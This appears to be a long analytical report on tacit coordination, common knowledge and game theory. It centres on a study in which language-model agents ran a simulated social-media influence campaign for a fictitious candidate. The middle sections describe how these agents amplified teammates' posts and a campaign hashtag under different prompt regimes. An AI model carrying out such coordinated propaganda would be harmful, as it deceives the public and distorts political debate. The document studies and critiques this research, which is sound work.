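# Can Telling AI Agents Who Shares Their Goals Replace Deliberation? Focal Points, Common Knowledge and the Evidence

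## What does it mean to coordinate without talking?

Tacit coordination means making compatible choices without exchanging messages about them. Drivers do it when they keep to the same side of an unmarked road, and so do a couple who lose each other in a department store and both think of the same place to look. The philosopher David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century, using the example of two people rowing a boat, each of whom has to match the other's stroke. It is now part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. More recently, researchers have given the same problem to groups of computer programs that run on language models. In this report, "agent" means either a person or a program.

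### Ten meeting places

Two agents want to meet at one of ten places, all alike, and each must choose a place without hearing from the other. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. This is a matching game, in which the players gain only if they choose the same option. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the smallest version, with two options, and compares it to two drivers who need to pick the same side of the road and care much less which side it is.

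If both agents choose at random among the ten places, they meet one time in ten, because wherever one goes, the other has a one in ten chance of going there too. A third agent would also have to choose that place, which lowers the chance to one in a hundred. With n places and k agents, the chance that they all meet is (1/n)^(k−1), so ten agents choosing among ten places would all meet about once in a billion tries.

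An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose both agents go to place 4. Either of them, by moving to place 7 alone, would swap a payoff of 1 for a payoff of 0, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium. The same holds for every other place. Of the hundred possible pairs of choices, ten are meetings; all ten are equilibria, and all ten pay exactly the same. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), worked through the case of three places and found three equilibria, with both agents indifferent between them. (Choosing at random is an equilibrium too, oddly enough. Against a partner who might be anywhere, every place is as good as every other, so neither agent can do better by changing. They just don't meet very often.)

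The two agents want the same thing but still have no reason to prefer one place to another. Thinking harder doesn't obviously help, because the best place for each agent is wherever the other will be, and the other is trying to solve the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a couple, Liz and Robert, who are searching for each other in a shop with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go there only if she expects him, so he needs an expectation about her expectation, then one about her expectation of his, and so on with no natural place to stop.

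Agents can coordinate by doing different things. Lewis also describes campers looking for firewood, who do best when each goes in a different direction. Two campers choosing at random among ten directions will pick different ones nine times in ten, whereas two agents choosing at random among ten meeting places will meet only one time in ten. A group's success at coordinating without talking is therefore hard to judge unless one knows how often it would have succeeded by chance.

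### Schelling's questions

People match each other's choices much more often than chance would predict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave a series of puzzles to a sample of respondents that he admitted was unscientific. In the best known, respondents had to choose where two people should go to meet in New York City. The two have not been told where to meet, have no earlier understanding, and cannot communicate. Each knows only that the other faces the same puzzle. A follow-up question gave the date and asked for the exact minute to meet.

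An absolute majority of the respondents chose Grand Central Station, most specifically its information booth, and nearly all of them chose noon. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, and New York has a good many more than ten places to meet. Schelling thought the choice of station might reflect where he had found his respondents, which was New Haven, Connecticut. His other puzzles left less room for local habit:

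| Puzzle | What respondents chose | Chance that two random choosers match |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads 36, tails 6 | 1 in 2 |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 | 1 in 6 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | 24 of 41 chose the upper left corner | 1 in 16 |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 | Practically none |
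| Split $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 split it evenly | About 1 in 100, in whole dollars |

These are counts of individual answers, but the players need their answers to match. Two people from the heads-or-tails group would match about three times in four. For the grid, two respondents would both choose the upper left corner about one time in three, roughly five times the rate of random choice. The row of six numbers would have produced fewer matches than the counts may suggest, because 7 and 100 were almost equally popular and two people who each picked a sensible answer would often have picked different ones. The sample was small and informal, but the general finding has held up. According to *Modeling and predicting individual tacit coordination ability*, many experiments since Schelling's have found that people converge more often than the standard game-theoretic analysis predicts.

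Schelling called this kind of answer a focal point, an option that players choose because it stands out and each expects the others to see that it does. Salience is the property of standing out from the other options. Lewis tied it to being unique in some conspicuous respect. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* takes up this definition and argues that salience may explain what people do without giving them a reason to do it.

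Uniqueness mattered a good deal in Schelling's own trials. In one set of puzzles, two parachutists with identical maps have to find each other. One map showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven respondents chose the house and so would have met, while four others each chose a different crossroads. Houses may catch the eye more than crossroads do, but if the map had shown three equally prominent houses, two people who each headed for a house would have had only a one-in-three chance of meeting.

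If one of the ten meeting places has a fountain, the payoffs don't change and there are still ten equally good equilibria, but one of them stands out. The fountain helps even if the agents don't always choose it. If each agent goes there half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine places, they meet about 28% of the time. If each goes there 90% of the time, they meet about 81% of the time. But the fountain has to stand out to both of them, and an agent who notices it but doubts that the other has noticed it is not much better off than before.

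Schelling wrote that prominence depends on the time, the place and the people. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might all walk to its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. His most famous answer, Grand Central Station, may also have become less obvious over time. *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that its writer had often visited Manhattan but had not been inside Grand Central for at least twenty years, and usually arrived by train at Penn Station. A newcomer who followed Schelling's answer and a regular visitor who followed habit could each choose a place that seemed obvious and fail to meet.

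### Knowing, and knowing that others know

An agent predicts what the others will do partly from what it thinks they know. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Email offers an everyday case in which the two come apart, as Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, points out. Suppose an organiser writes to both agents to say that place 4 has a fountain. If she copies them openly, with both addresses in the cc line, each can see that the other was on the list, and can see that the other can see it too. If she uses bcc, the "blind" copy that hides the list of recipients, each agent reads exactly the same words and has no idea whether anyone else has read them. Both agents know about the fountain either way. With the blind copy their knowledge is mutual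 and no more than that, and an agent who would like to go to place 4 has to wonder whether the other has ever heard of its fountain. (Strictly, the open copy falls a little short as well, since either agent may suspect that the other never opened it.)

No one can think through an endless list of thoughts about thoughts. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people instead treat a visibly public event as common knowledge straight away. In one of their studies, participants watched videos of events, such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill. The researchers then asked whether it was justified to credit the guards with a belief eighteen layers deep, of the form "she knows that he knows that she knows". Agreement was 89.5% when the witnesses had been in full view of each other and 17.5%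 when each had watched from hiding. The second figure should have been zero, so people sometimes see common knowledge where there is none, but the gap suggests they are mostly sensitive to whether an event was public.

### What an AI agent learns before it acts

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model repeatedly and turns its output into actions, such as publishing a post or starting another program. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus* (2026), which came from an international exchange among AI safety researchers, defines AI agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals.

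Developers usually give such an agent its standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the rest of its input. The system prompt includes the agent's goal and, if the developer chooses, the names of its teammates. Here, saying that a language-model agent "knows" its goal or its teammates means only that it has this information and can use it to choose what to do. It implies nothing about consciousness.

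A shared goal is a goal that two or more agents each hold or receive. Agents can share a goal even if their payoffs differ. In the ten-places example the payoffs match perfectly, but Schelling also tried a version of heads or tails in which both players win if they agree, but win different amounts. If they agree on heads, one gets $3 and the other $2, and if they agree on tails, the amounts are swapped. Both players want to match, but one prefers heads and the other prefers tails.

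A designer can help a group of agents pursue a shared goal together by giving them information or by letting them talk. Goal disclosure means telling an agent which other agents have the same goal. In the ten-places example, this might be one extra line in each system prompt saying that the other agent is also trying to meet. Deliberation means that the agents exchange proposals or messages before acting to settle on a joint plan. For example, one agent proposes place 4, the other accepts, and both go there.

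Deliberation solves the ten-places problem, and goal disclosure alone doesn't seem to. Yet in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated an influence campaign on social media and found that agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as strongly as agents that also deliberated and voted.

Explaining coordination without talking requires distinguishing three things an agent may know: what the goal is, who shares it, and which of several acceptable actions the others will take. Game theorists call a player's belief about what the others will choose its conjecture. An agent that knows only that it should meet someone at one of the ten places has one chance in ten of succeeding. If it learns that it is meeting agent B, but knows nothing else about B, its chance is still one in ten. If it learns that B is going to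 place 4, it can succeed every time, even without knowing why B is going there.

The separation is not always clean in practice, because knowing who the others are can help an agent guess what they will do. Schelling listed the parties' identities, and what they know about each other, among the things that may supply a focal point. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a couple separated in a department store both go to the coffee bar, since both love cappuccino and each knows the other does. Two strangers who also wanted to meet, and knew each other's names, would have much less information to guess from.

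The first question is whether telling the agents in the simulation who shared their goal worked as a focal point, by making some course of action stand out to all of them. The second is when common knowledge of a shared goal is enough for coordination. Two agents facing ten identical meeting places could have this knowledge and still miss each other nine times in ten.

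## What happened when AI agents were told who shared their goal?

Orlando and colleagues presented their simulation at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026. They wanted to know what an online influence campaign would look like if programs ran it without human help, but their method also suits the study of coordination. They gave one group of agents only a goal, gave a second group the same goal and the names of their teammates, and let a third group deliberate as well. Then they measured how closely the agents in each group worked together.

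### A small imitation of X

Each run placed 50 agents on a simulated social network modelled on X for 50 steps. Ten were campaign agents and 40 played ordinary users, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's account of the work. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model Meta released in December 2024. The campaign agents had to promote a fictitious political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The ordinary users had profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election, and half of them sympathised with the campaign's message while the other half opposed it.

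At each step, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts picked at random. It could write a post, reply, re-share or stay silent. It also had a memory of its past interactions and could see how its earlier posts had performed.

The researchers ran this set-up ten times under each of three regimes. Under Common Goal, a campaign agent's system prompt contained the candidate, the hashtag and a personal profile, but not its teammates' names. The prompt also described the agent as an operator in "an orchestrated influence campaign", which suggested that it wasn't working alone.

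Teammate Awareness added the names of all the other campaign agents. This is the goal disclosure whose effect is in question.

Collective Decision-Making kept the Teammate Awareness prompt and added deliberation every five steps. Each campaign agent received a summary of how the team had performed since the last session, including how much each member had posted, how other users had responded and which teammates had interacted. Each agent then wrote three recommendations for the next five steps. A separate program, the "orchestrator", grouped similar recommendations, counted how many agents had made each one, and sent the five most popular to the whole team.

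The agents had only a limited form of what Orlando and colleagues call discussion and voting. They wrote their recommendations independently, and the vote was a count of how often each idea came up. An agent that disagreed with a teammate's proposal could only make a different one in the next session. Ten agents that could argue, divide up the work and promise to do their share might have gained more from talking than these did.

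Besides a plan, the sessions gave the agents performance summaries that showed which posts and teammates were attracting attention. Agents under Teammate Awareness got no such summaries. If the deliberating agents did better on some measure, the extra information could be the reason.

### Measuring coordination

Coordination is easy to score in the ten-places game because the agents either meet or they don't. A social media campaign has no single moment of success, so the researchers used several metrics, which don't all measure the same thing.

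The simplest measure is in-group re-sharing, the proportion of campaign agents' re-shares that went to posts by other campaign agents. If every account posted equally often and an agent picked posts at random, about 18% of its re-shares would go to the nine other campaign agents. The figure was already 83% under Common Goal. These agents had no list of teammates, but they all had the same candidate to promote and a hashtag that at first nobody else was using, so it was probably easy to identify some teammates from their posts. The experiment therefore compares agents that had to find their teammates with agents that were given a list.

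Several measures describe the network of replies and re-shares among the campaign agents. Density is the share of possible links that actually appeared. Reciprocity is the share of links that ran in both directions, and the clustering coefficient is higher when two agents that are both linked to a third are also linked to each other. (The density figures probably count two agents as linked if either had replied to or re-shared the other. If nine in ten of all one-way links had existed, nearly nine in ten would have been returned, and the reported reciprocity is well below that.)

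The researchers measured text similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the campaign agents' original posts in pairs, and a score close to 1 means the two posts were very similar.

The last measure of joint behaviour is how far campaign agents re-shared the same posts, whoever had written them. The researchers scored each pair of agents from 0, for no posts in common, to 1, for an identical pattern of re-sharing. The method gives less weight to posts that many agents re-shared. Without this weighting, two agents that each re-shared ten posts and had three in common would score 0.30. In its simplest form, the weighting ignores a post that every agent re-shared, so the score may understate how often the whole team re-shared the same post.

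The table gives the averages for the 50-agent runs. Its last column shows how far goal disclosure alone took the agents from their Common Goal score to their Collective Decision-Making score:

share of gap closed = (Teammate Awareness − Common Goal) / (Collective Decision-Making − Common Goal)

A figure of 100% means that agents with a list of teammates did as well as agents that also deliberated, and a higher figure means they did better.

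| Measure | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 108% |
| Follows that went to teammates | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Replies that went to teammates | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 65% |
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 125% |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 89% |
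| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 156% |
| Positive tone of replies to teammates | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 85% |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Re-sharing the same posts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38% |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 42% |

### How much of the gap did disclosure close?

Orlando and colleagues' main finding, that disclosure can be "nearly equivalent" to deliberation, holds for who interacted with whom but not for what the agents wrote and re-shared. Disclosure closed the whole gap with deliberation for in-group re-sharing, following, density and reciprocity, and most of it for clustering. It closed about a fifth of the gap for text similarity, under two-fifths for re-sharing the same posts, and a little over two-fifths for hashtag use.

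A list of names helps more with some of these tasks than with others. An agent that wants to re-share its teammates' posts needs to know only who they are, because any of their posts will do. To re-share the same post as a teammate, it has to pick the same one out of many, and knowing the names isn't enough to do that. Suppose two agents have the same thirty posts by teammates in their feeds and each re-shares one at random. Both get a perfect score for in-group re-sharing, but they pick the same post only one time in thirty. Of the three things an agent may know, disclosure supplied who shared the goal, and it did best on the measures for which that was nearly enough.

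These percentages are rough, because many of them divide one small difference by another. The published scores have two decimal places, and rounding alone means the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 40% for text similarity, and between a quarter and a half for re-sharing the same posts. When the gap is tiny, the percentage becomes meaningless. For example, the average depth of cascades (the chains of replies and re-shares that a campaign post set off) was 0.51 under Common Goal, 0.58 under Teammate Awareness and 0.53 under Collective Decision-Making. By this calculation, disclosure would have closed 350% of the gap.

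Some scores also had little room to rise. Once 96% of re-shares go to teammates, deliberation can hardly raise that figure, and ten agents interacting for 50 steps will link to nearly everyone on the team anyway. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call network saturation. Their larger simulation, which ran 500 agents, 100 of them campaign agents, for 300 steps, helps address it. To save computing time, they gave each agent only a 4% chance of acting at any step, so agents acted about twelve times on average.

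| Measure, 500 agents | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 80% |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.064 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 91% |
| Reciprocity | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 76% |
| Text similarity | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 130% |
| Re-sharing the same posts | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 33% |

With 100 campaign agents, density was far below its maximum, and disclosure still closed four-fifths of the gap. So saturation doesn't explain the main result, although deliberation now did slightly better than disclosure on all the network measures. For re-sharing the same posts, disclosure closed a third of the gap, which is consistent with the small simulations.

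The small runs and the large one gave different results for text similarity. In the small runs, disclosure barely changed it and deliberation added most of the increase. In the large one, disclosure accounted for all of the increase, and agents that deliberated wrote slightly less alike than those that only had the list. Disclosure also raised the positive tone of replies by 0.11 in the small runs but by only 0.01 in the large one. However, the researchers ran the large simulation only once per regime, so how much its scores would vary from run to run is unknown. The evidence for deliberation's advantage is stronger for getting agents to re-share the same posts than for getting them to write alike.

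Campaign agents that knew only their goal already wrote similar posts, scoring 0.86 on text similarity, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for ordinary users. Part of the difference arises because the ordinary users included people on both political sides. Still, ten copies of one language model, all told to promote the same candidate, will write similar posts without coordinating.

This had a moderate effect on ordinary users. They re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average under Common Goal, 1.02 times under Teammate Awareness and 1.19 times under Collective Decision-Making, so disclosure closed about three-fifths of the gap between the first and third regimes. In all three, there was about one reply for every three posts, and the campaign reached a similarly varied set of users.

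### Which differences did the researchers test?

Orlando and colleagues did not run significance tests on the network measures or the rates of hashtag use because, they explain, ten runs per regime give too little statistical power. They call the rise in in-group re-sharing significant but report no test of it. For text similarity, tone and re-sharing the same posts, they report that both better-informed regimes differed from Common Goal, with p-values below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the regimes had the same effect.

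The most important comparison for the headline is between Teammate Awareness and Collective Decision-Making. The paper reports a test of it for only one measure of coordination, re-sharing the same posts, and the deliberating agents did significantly better on that measure. For the other measures, "nearly equivalent" means that the averages look close. Density, for example, was 0.90 under Teammate Awareness (with a reported spread of 0.06) and 0.87 under Collective Decision-Making (0.04). These numbers give no good reason to think that deliberation made the network less dense, but they can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

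The tests that the researchers did run have a weakness, which is that they treat every pair of posts, every reply or every pair of agents as a separate observation. Ten campaign agents form 45 pairs, so ten runs yield 450 pairs, but the agents in a run read and respond to each other for 50 steps, so what one does affects all the rest. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether this matters. They gave private briefs to each member of groups made up of eight copies of one model, and let some groups talk about a budget for 30 rounds. Answers to a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, shifted more in the groups that had talked than in groups with the same briefs and no conversation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation, and that counting agents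 or posts separately overstates the evidence.

By that standard, the campaign study has ten observations per regime. The 0.01 difference in text similarity between Common Goal and Teammate Awareness then looks doubtful, because the reported spread is 0.08. The 0.15 rise in density looks solid, since its spread is 0.05 or 0.06.

Ten runs per condition would have been enough to test a difference of that size. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty runs into two sets of ten. If every Teammate Awareness run had a higher density than every Common Goal run, a two-sided exact test would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000. Zheng and colleagues used tests of this kind to compare only eight groups with five, and got a p-value of 0.0008 in one of their two scenarios.

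### The names came with an order

Orlando and colleagues' description of the regimes doesn't match the prompts in the paper's appendix. They write that the regimes changed the agents' instructions "solely by modulating the information available to them", and that no agent received "explicit coordination guidelines". But besides the list of names, the Teammate Awareness prompt includes the sentences "You must actively coordinate your activities with the following users" and "Coordination is not optional". It also tells each agent to keep in mind what its teammates are doing and how it can "support or build upon it".

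The prompt prescribes no particular tactic, such as re-sharing a named teammate's posts at a set time, but it does more than tell agents who their teammates are. It orders them to support their teammates' activities, and on a social network the obvious ways to do that are to re-share their posts and reply to them, which is what in-group re-sharing and density measure.

The difference between Common Goal and Teammate Awareness is therefore the combined effect of the names and the instruction to coordinate. The names alone might have produced most of it, since an agent that wants its hashtag to spread has a reason to help others who want the same. Or the agents might have made little use of the names without the instruction. Testing this would require a regime with the names and no instruction, and ideally another that tells agents to coordinate with unnamed teammates. No such experiment, and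 no replication of the original, seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The comparison between Teammate Awareness and Collective Decision-Making doesn't have this problem, because both prompts contained the order. The study supports the claim that agents with a list of teammates and an order to work with them gained little, on several measures, from also holding planning sessions. It can't support Orlando and colleagues' stronger conclusion that "simple awareness of team composition is sufficient".

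Other simulations suggest that the way instructions are written could matter a great deal. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Two of the researchers, Jinyi Ye and Emilio Ferrara, had also worked on the campaign study. The instructions described a strategic player out to maximise its own long-term payoff. Agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the instructions were in ordinary prose, but only 23.0% of the time when nearly the same content was in a bulleted list. The effect varied by model, and for DeepSeek's the largest difference between formats was under eight percentage points.

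The same researchers also simulated a social network of 100 agents and again changed only the format of the agents' profiles. With GPT-5.2, the agents took the same type of action across formats 99.7% of the time, but chose the same target only 55.1% of the time. The format should have been irrelevant, but it changed whose posts the agents re-shared and replied to, which is also what most of the measures in the campaign study track. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim about the mechanism behind a simulated result needs to be checked in plausible alternative versions of the simulation, and the claim about awareness of teammates has not been checked this way.

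*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* reports an experiment closer to the missing one. Groups of agents played a guessing game without communicating and with only minimal feedback on the group's performance. Giving each agent a persona made the agents differ from one another in stable ways. Adding an instruction to think about what the other agents might do changed how the groups coordinated, although the agents had learned nothing new about each other. The game is very unlike a social media campaign, but the result makes it harder to assume that the instruction in the Teammate Awareness prompt had no effect of its own.

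### The agents could see what their teammates did

Unlike the players in Schelling's puzzles, who choose once without knowing the other's choice, the campaign agents chose repeatedly and in public. The network had only 50 accounts, so a feed of up to 100 posts could show an agent much of what everyone had recently written and which posts were popular. An agent with a list of its teammates could look for their names, see what they were promoting and join in.

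Agents could also reply to one another. Under Teammate Awareness, 64% of the campaign agents' replies went to teammates. Orlando and colleagues describe the coordination in this regime as arising "even in the absence of direct communication or planning". The agents had no private channel or planning sessions, but they exchanged many public messages, and no rule prevented an agent from using a reply to suggest what to do next.

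Agents can sometimes coordinate through visible traces of each other's work even when they have no information about teammates. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked on related tasks and had access to a data store, which their instructions described as a convenience for their own use. Nobody had told them that other agents existed, yet some read and used intermediate results that a partner had left there. Whether agents saved such results depended heavily on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash never did so in 100 trials, those on Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50, and those on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always did. Agents could coordinate this way without intending to, as long as one left something useful where another would find it.

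This also affects how to read the high scores under Common Goal. Agents without a list could see the same public posts as agents with one, and they still sent 83% of their re-shares to teammates, so disclosure added to a pattern that was already strong.

### How the researchers explain the result

Orlando and colleagues attribute the effect of disclosure to what they call a lightweight form of social learning, in which agents imitate whatever has worked for their teammates. Their evidence is the agents' own explanations of their actions. One agent said it wanted to re-share a post "because it has already gained engagement from several teammates", and that another re-share could bring it to a wider audience. Another reported "repeating a similar message that has already gained some engagement and support".

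These explanations fit the imitation account and make sense for agents that could see each other's posts, but they are weaker evidence than the measurements. A language model's stated reason for an action may not be what produced it, and the researchers don't report how often agents gave such reasons. Their examples come from the two regimes in which agents had the list of teammates, so the reader can't tell whether agents under Common Goal gave similar reasons. The second explanation doesn't mention teammates, so an agent that had never seen the list could have written it.

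The recommendations from the planning sessions are easier to connect with the scores. Agents repeatedly proposed that the team boost its best-performing posts, and one recommendation named two teammates whose posts were doing well. Such proposals direct everyone to the same posts, which may be why deliberating agents re-shared the same posts more often. Other recommendations were vaguer. Several agents urged everyone to adopt "shared key phrases", but in the published extracts they didn't propose any. This is like players in the ten-places game agreeing to meet at the same place without naming it.

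In the university's account, Ballon quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that even simple AI agents can coordinate and amplify each other "without human control". No human chose the agents' actions during a run, but humans had named the team and ordered its members to coordinate. Luceri also stressed that the study was only a simulation.

The paper lists several limits. The network was small and had no moderators, the campaign used one hashtag, and campaign agents made up a fifth of the population, which is more than on a real platform. All the main results come from one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers tried smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the agents often failed to produce suitable campaign posts. Orlando and colleagues therefore present their figures as comparisons between regimes, not as estimates of what a real campaign would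 achieve. Llama 3.3 70B is well behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody has shown whether stronger models would get more out of a list of teammates, or more out of deliberation.

Telling agents who the others are doesn't always help a group. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave cooperative tasks to groups of nine to twenty-five agents, running on models from up to five families. Groups in which agents could see each other's model family split into clusters of agents with the same label, though nothing in the tasks rewarded this, and used 55% more text on average to reach a decision. These labels divided agents that were supposed to work together, whereas the list of names in the campaign simulation identified exactly the agents that shared a goal.

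## Does common knowledge of a shared goal tell agents what to do?

It generally doesn't. Two agents can have common knowledge that they both want to meet and still have no reason to pick one of ten identical places over another. A shared goal determines which outcomes count as success, but when there are several, each agent also needs some idea of what the others will do. Game theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much of this knowledge is enough.

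### A test for common knowledge

The informal definition of common knowledge is an endless list of statements about who knows what. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, replaced the list with a test that an outsider can carry out in a few steps. (Morris Friedell had published a similar analysis in 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but Aumann usually gets the credit.)

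Aumann starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, so the event "the agents share a goal" is the set of all states in which they do. Each agent's information divides the states into cells, which together form the agent's information partition. The agent can tell which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is the true one.

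An agent knows an event if the event holds in every state of the agent's current cell. If Pᵢ(ω) is agent i's cell when the true state is ω, the knowledge operator Kᵢ turns an event E into the event that agent i knows E:

Kᵢ(E) = {ω : Pᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}

Applying one operator to the result of another gives knowledge about knowledge, so K_A(K_B(E)) is the event that A knows that B knows E.

Suppose a designer may notify agents A and B that they share a goal. She can do this privately, so that neither agent sees whether the other got a notice, or openly, so that both see everything. This gives five states:

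| State | Do they share a goal? | Who gets a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nobody |
| 2 | Yes | Only A, privately |
| 3 | Yes | Only B, privately |
| 4 | Yes | Both, privately |
| 5 | Yes | Both, openly |

A can tell only whether it got a notice and whether the notice was open, so its cells are {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5}. B's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}.

If the true state is 4, A knows only that the state is 2 or 4. The agents share a goal in both, so A knows that they share one. B knows only that the state is 3 or 4, and it also knows that they share a goal, so the fact is mutual knowledge. But A can't rule out state 2, in which B has received nothing and doesn't know whether they share a goal. A therefore doesn't know that B knows they share a goal.

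We can test for common knowledge by merging each of A's cells with every cell of B's that overlaps it, and repeating until no cells overlap. Mathematicians call the resulting partition the meet. An event is common knowledge if it holds throughout the cell of the meet that contains the true state. States 1 to 4 merge into one cell, because {2, 4} overlaps both {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and state 5 stays on its own. The shared goal is common knowledge in state 5 but not in state 4, because the merged cell includes state 1, where there is no shared goal.

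The test gives the same answer as the endless list because each merger corresponds to a thought about the other agent. In state 4, A thinks the true state might be 2, and in state 2, B would think it might be 1. So A can't rule out that B thinks they might not share a goal. Aumann showed that the merged cell contains exactly the states that some chain of such thoughts can reach. If the event holds in all of them, then every statement of the form "A knows that B knows that A knows…" is true, however long.

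Dividing the states into cells idealises the agents. It assumes that they are never wrong about what they know, always know that they know it, and always know what they don't know. It also seems to require that each agent knows how the other gets its information. Aumann argued that this adds no further assumption, since a complete description of a state already includes how information reaches each agent.

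Agents in state 4 might still coordinate if they had something close to common knowledge. But even in state 5, where they have full common knowledge, they know only that they both want to meet.

### Agreeing about facts

Aumann used his definition to prove the agreement theorem. A prior is the probability that someone gives an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The theorem states that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

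The proof uses the cell of the meet that contains the true state. This cell is made up of whole cells of A's partition, and because A's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value, q, in each of them. The event's probability given the whole cell is a weighted average of these values, so it is also q. By the same reasoning with B's cells, that probability equals B's posterior, r. Since the two agents share a prior, the event has only one probability given this cell, so q and r must be equal.

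Mutual knowledge isn't enough to rule out disagreement. In Aumann's example, four states, w, x, y and z, are equally likely, and an event holds in w and z. A can tell only whether the state is in {w, x} or {y, z}, and B can tell only whether it is in {w, x, y} or {z}. If the true state is w, A gives the event a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But B thinks the true state might be y, in which case A wouldn't know whether B's probability was 1/3 or 1. The probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and the two agents can go on disagreeing.

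People can learn from hearing each other's posteriors. Aumann imagines two people who think all possible values of a coin's bias are equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. The first now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second at 1/3. If they know that each has tossed only once, they can work out both results from each other's figures and settle on 1/2.

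The common prior is the most contested condition. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, which could count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

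None of this determines where the agents should meet. The theorem concerns how likely two agents think an event is, such as place 4 being open today, and they can agree on every such probability and still not know where to go. If each thinks the other is equally likely to be at any of the ten places, they have no disagreement to resolve but are no closer to meeting.

### What rationality rules out

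Game theorists call an agent rational if it chooses whatever gives it the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs. In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked what players might do if the payoffs and everyone's rationality were common knowledge and nothing else was. They concluded that each player would make a rationalizable choice, meaning one consistent with that common knowledge.

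This can rule out many options. Suppose each agent has two options besides the ten meeting places. It can stay at home, for a payoff of −1 whatever the other does, or visit the other's home, for a payoff of 1 if the other is in and −0.5 if not. A rational agent never stays at home, because going to any of the ten places yields at least 0. An agent that knows its partner is rational therefore knows that the partner will be out, so it won't visit the partner's home either.

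Further reasoning doesn't rule out any of the ten places. Going to place 4 is A's best choice if A expects B to go there. A can expect this if A thinks that B expects A to go there, and so on indefinitely. The same argument supports place 7. So A might go to place 4 and B to place 7 without either making a mistake that common knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality could have prevented. All 100 pairs of choices remain possible, and in 90 of them A and B go to different places.

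The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where the failure is worse. Two players can each hold back or push ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both push ahead, they get nothing. Pushing ahead is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Both players may think this, in which case both push ahead and get nothing. Their choices are rationalizable, but either player would have held back if they had known what the other believed.

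Goal disclosure mostly gives agents information about payoffs, so its effects should be similar to those of other payoff information. A campaign agent that knows its teammate wants the same candidate to win can rule out the teammate deliberately helping the other side, but not any of the thirty posts that would serve the candidate equally well.

### What would guarantee an equilibrium?

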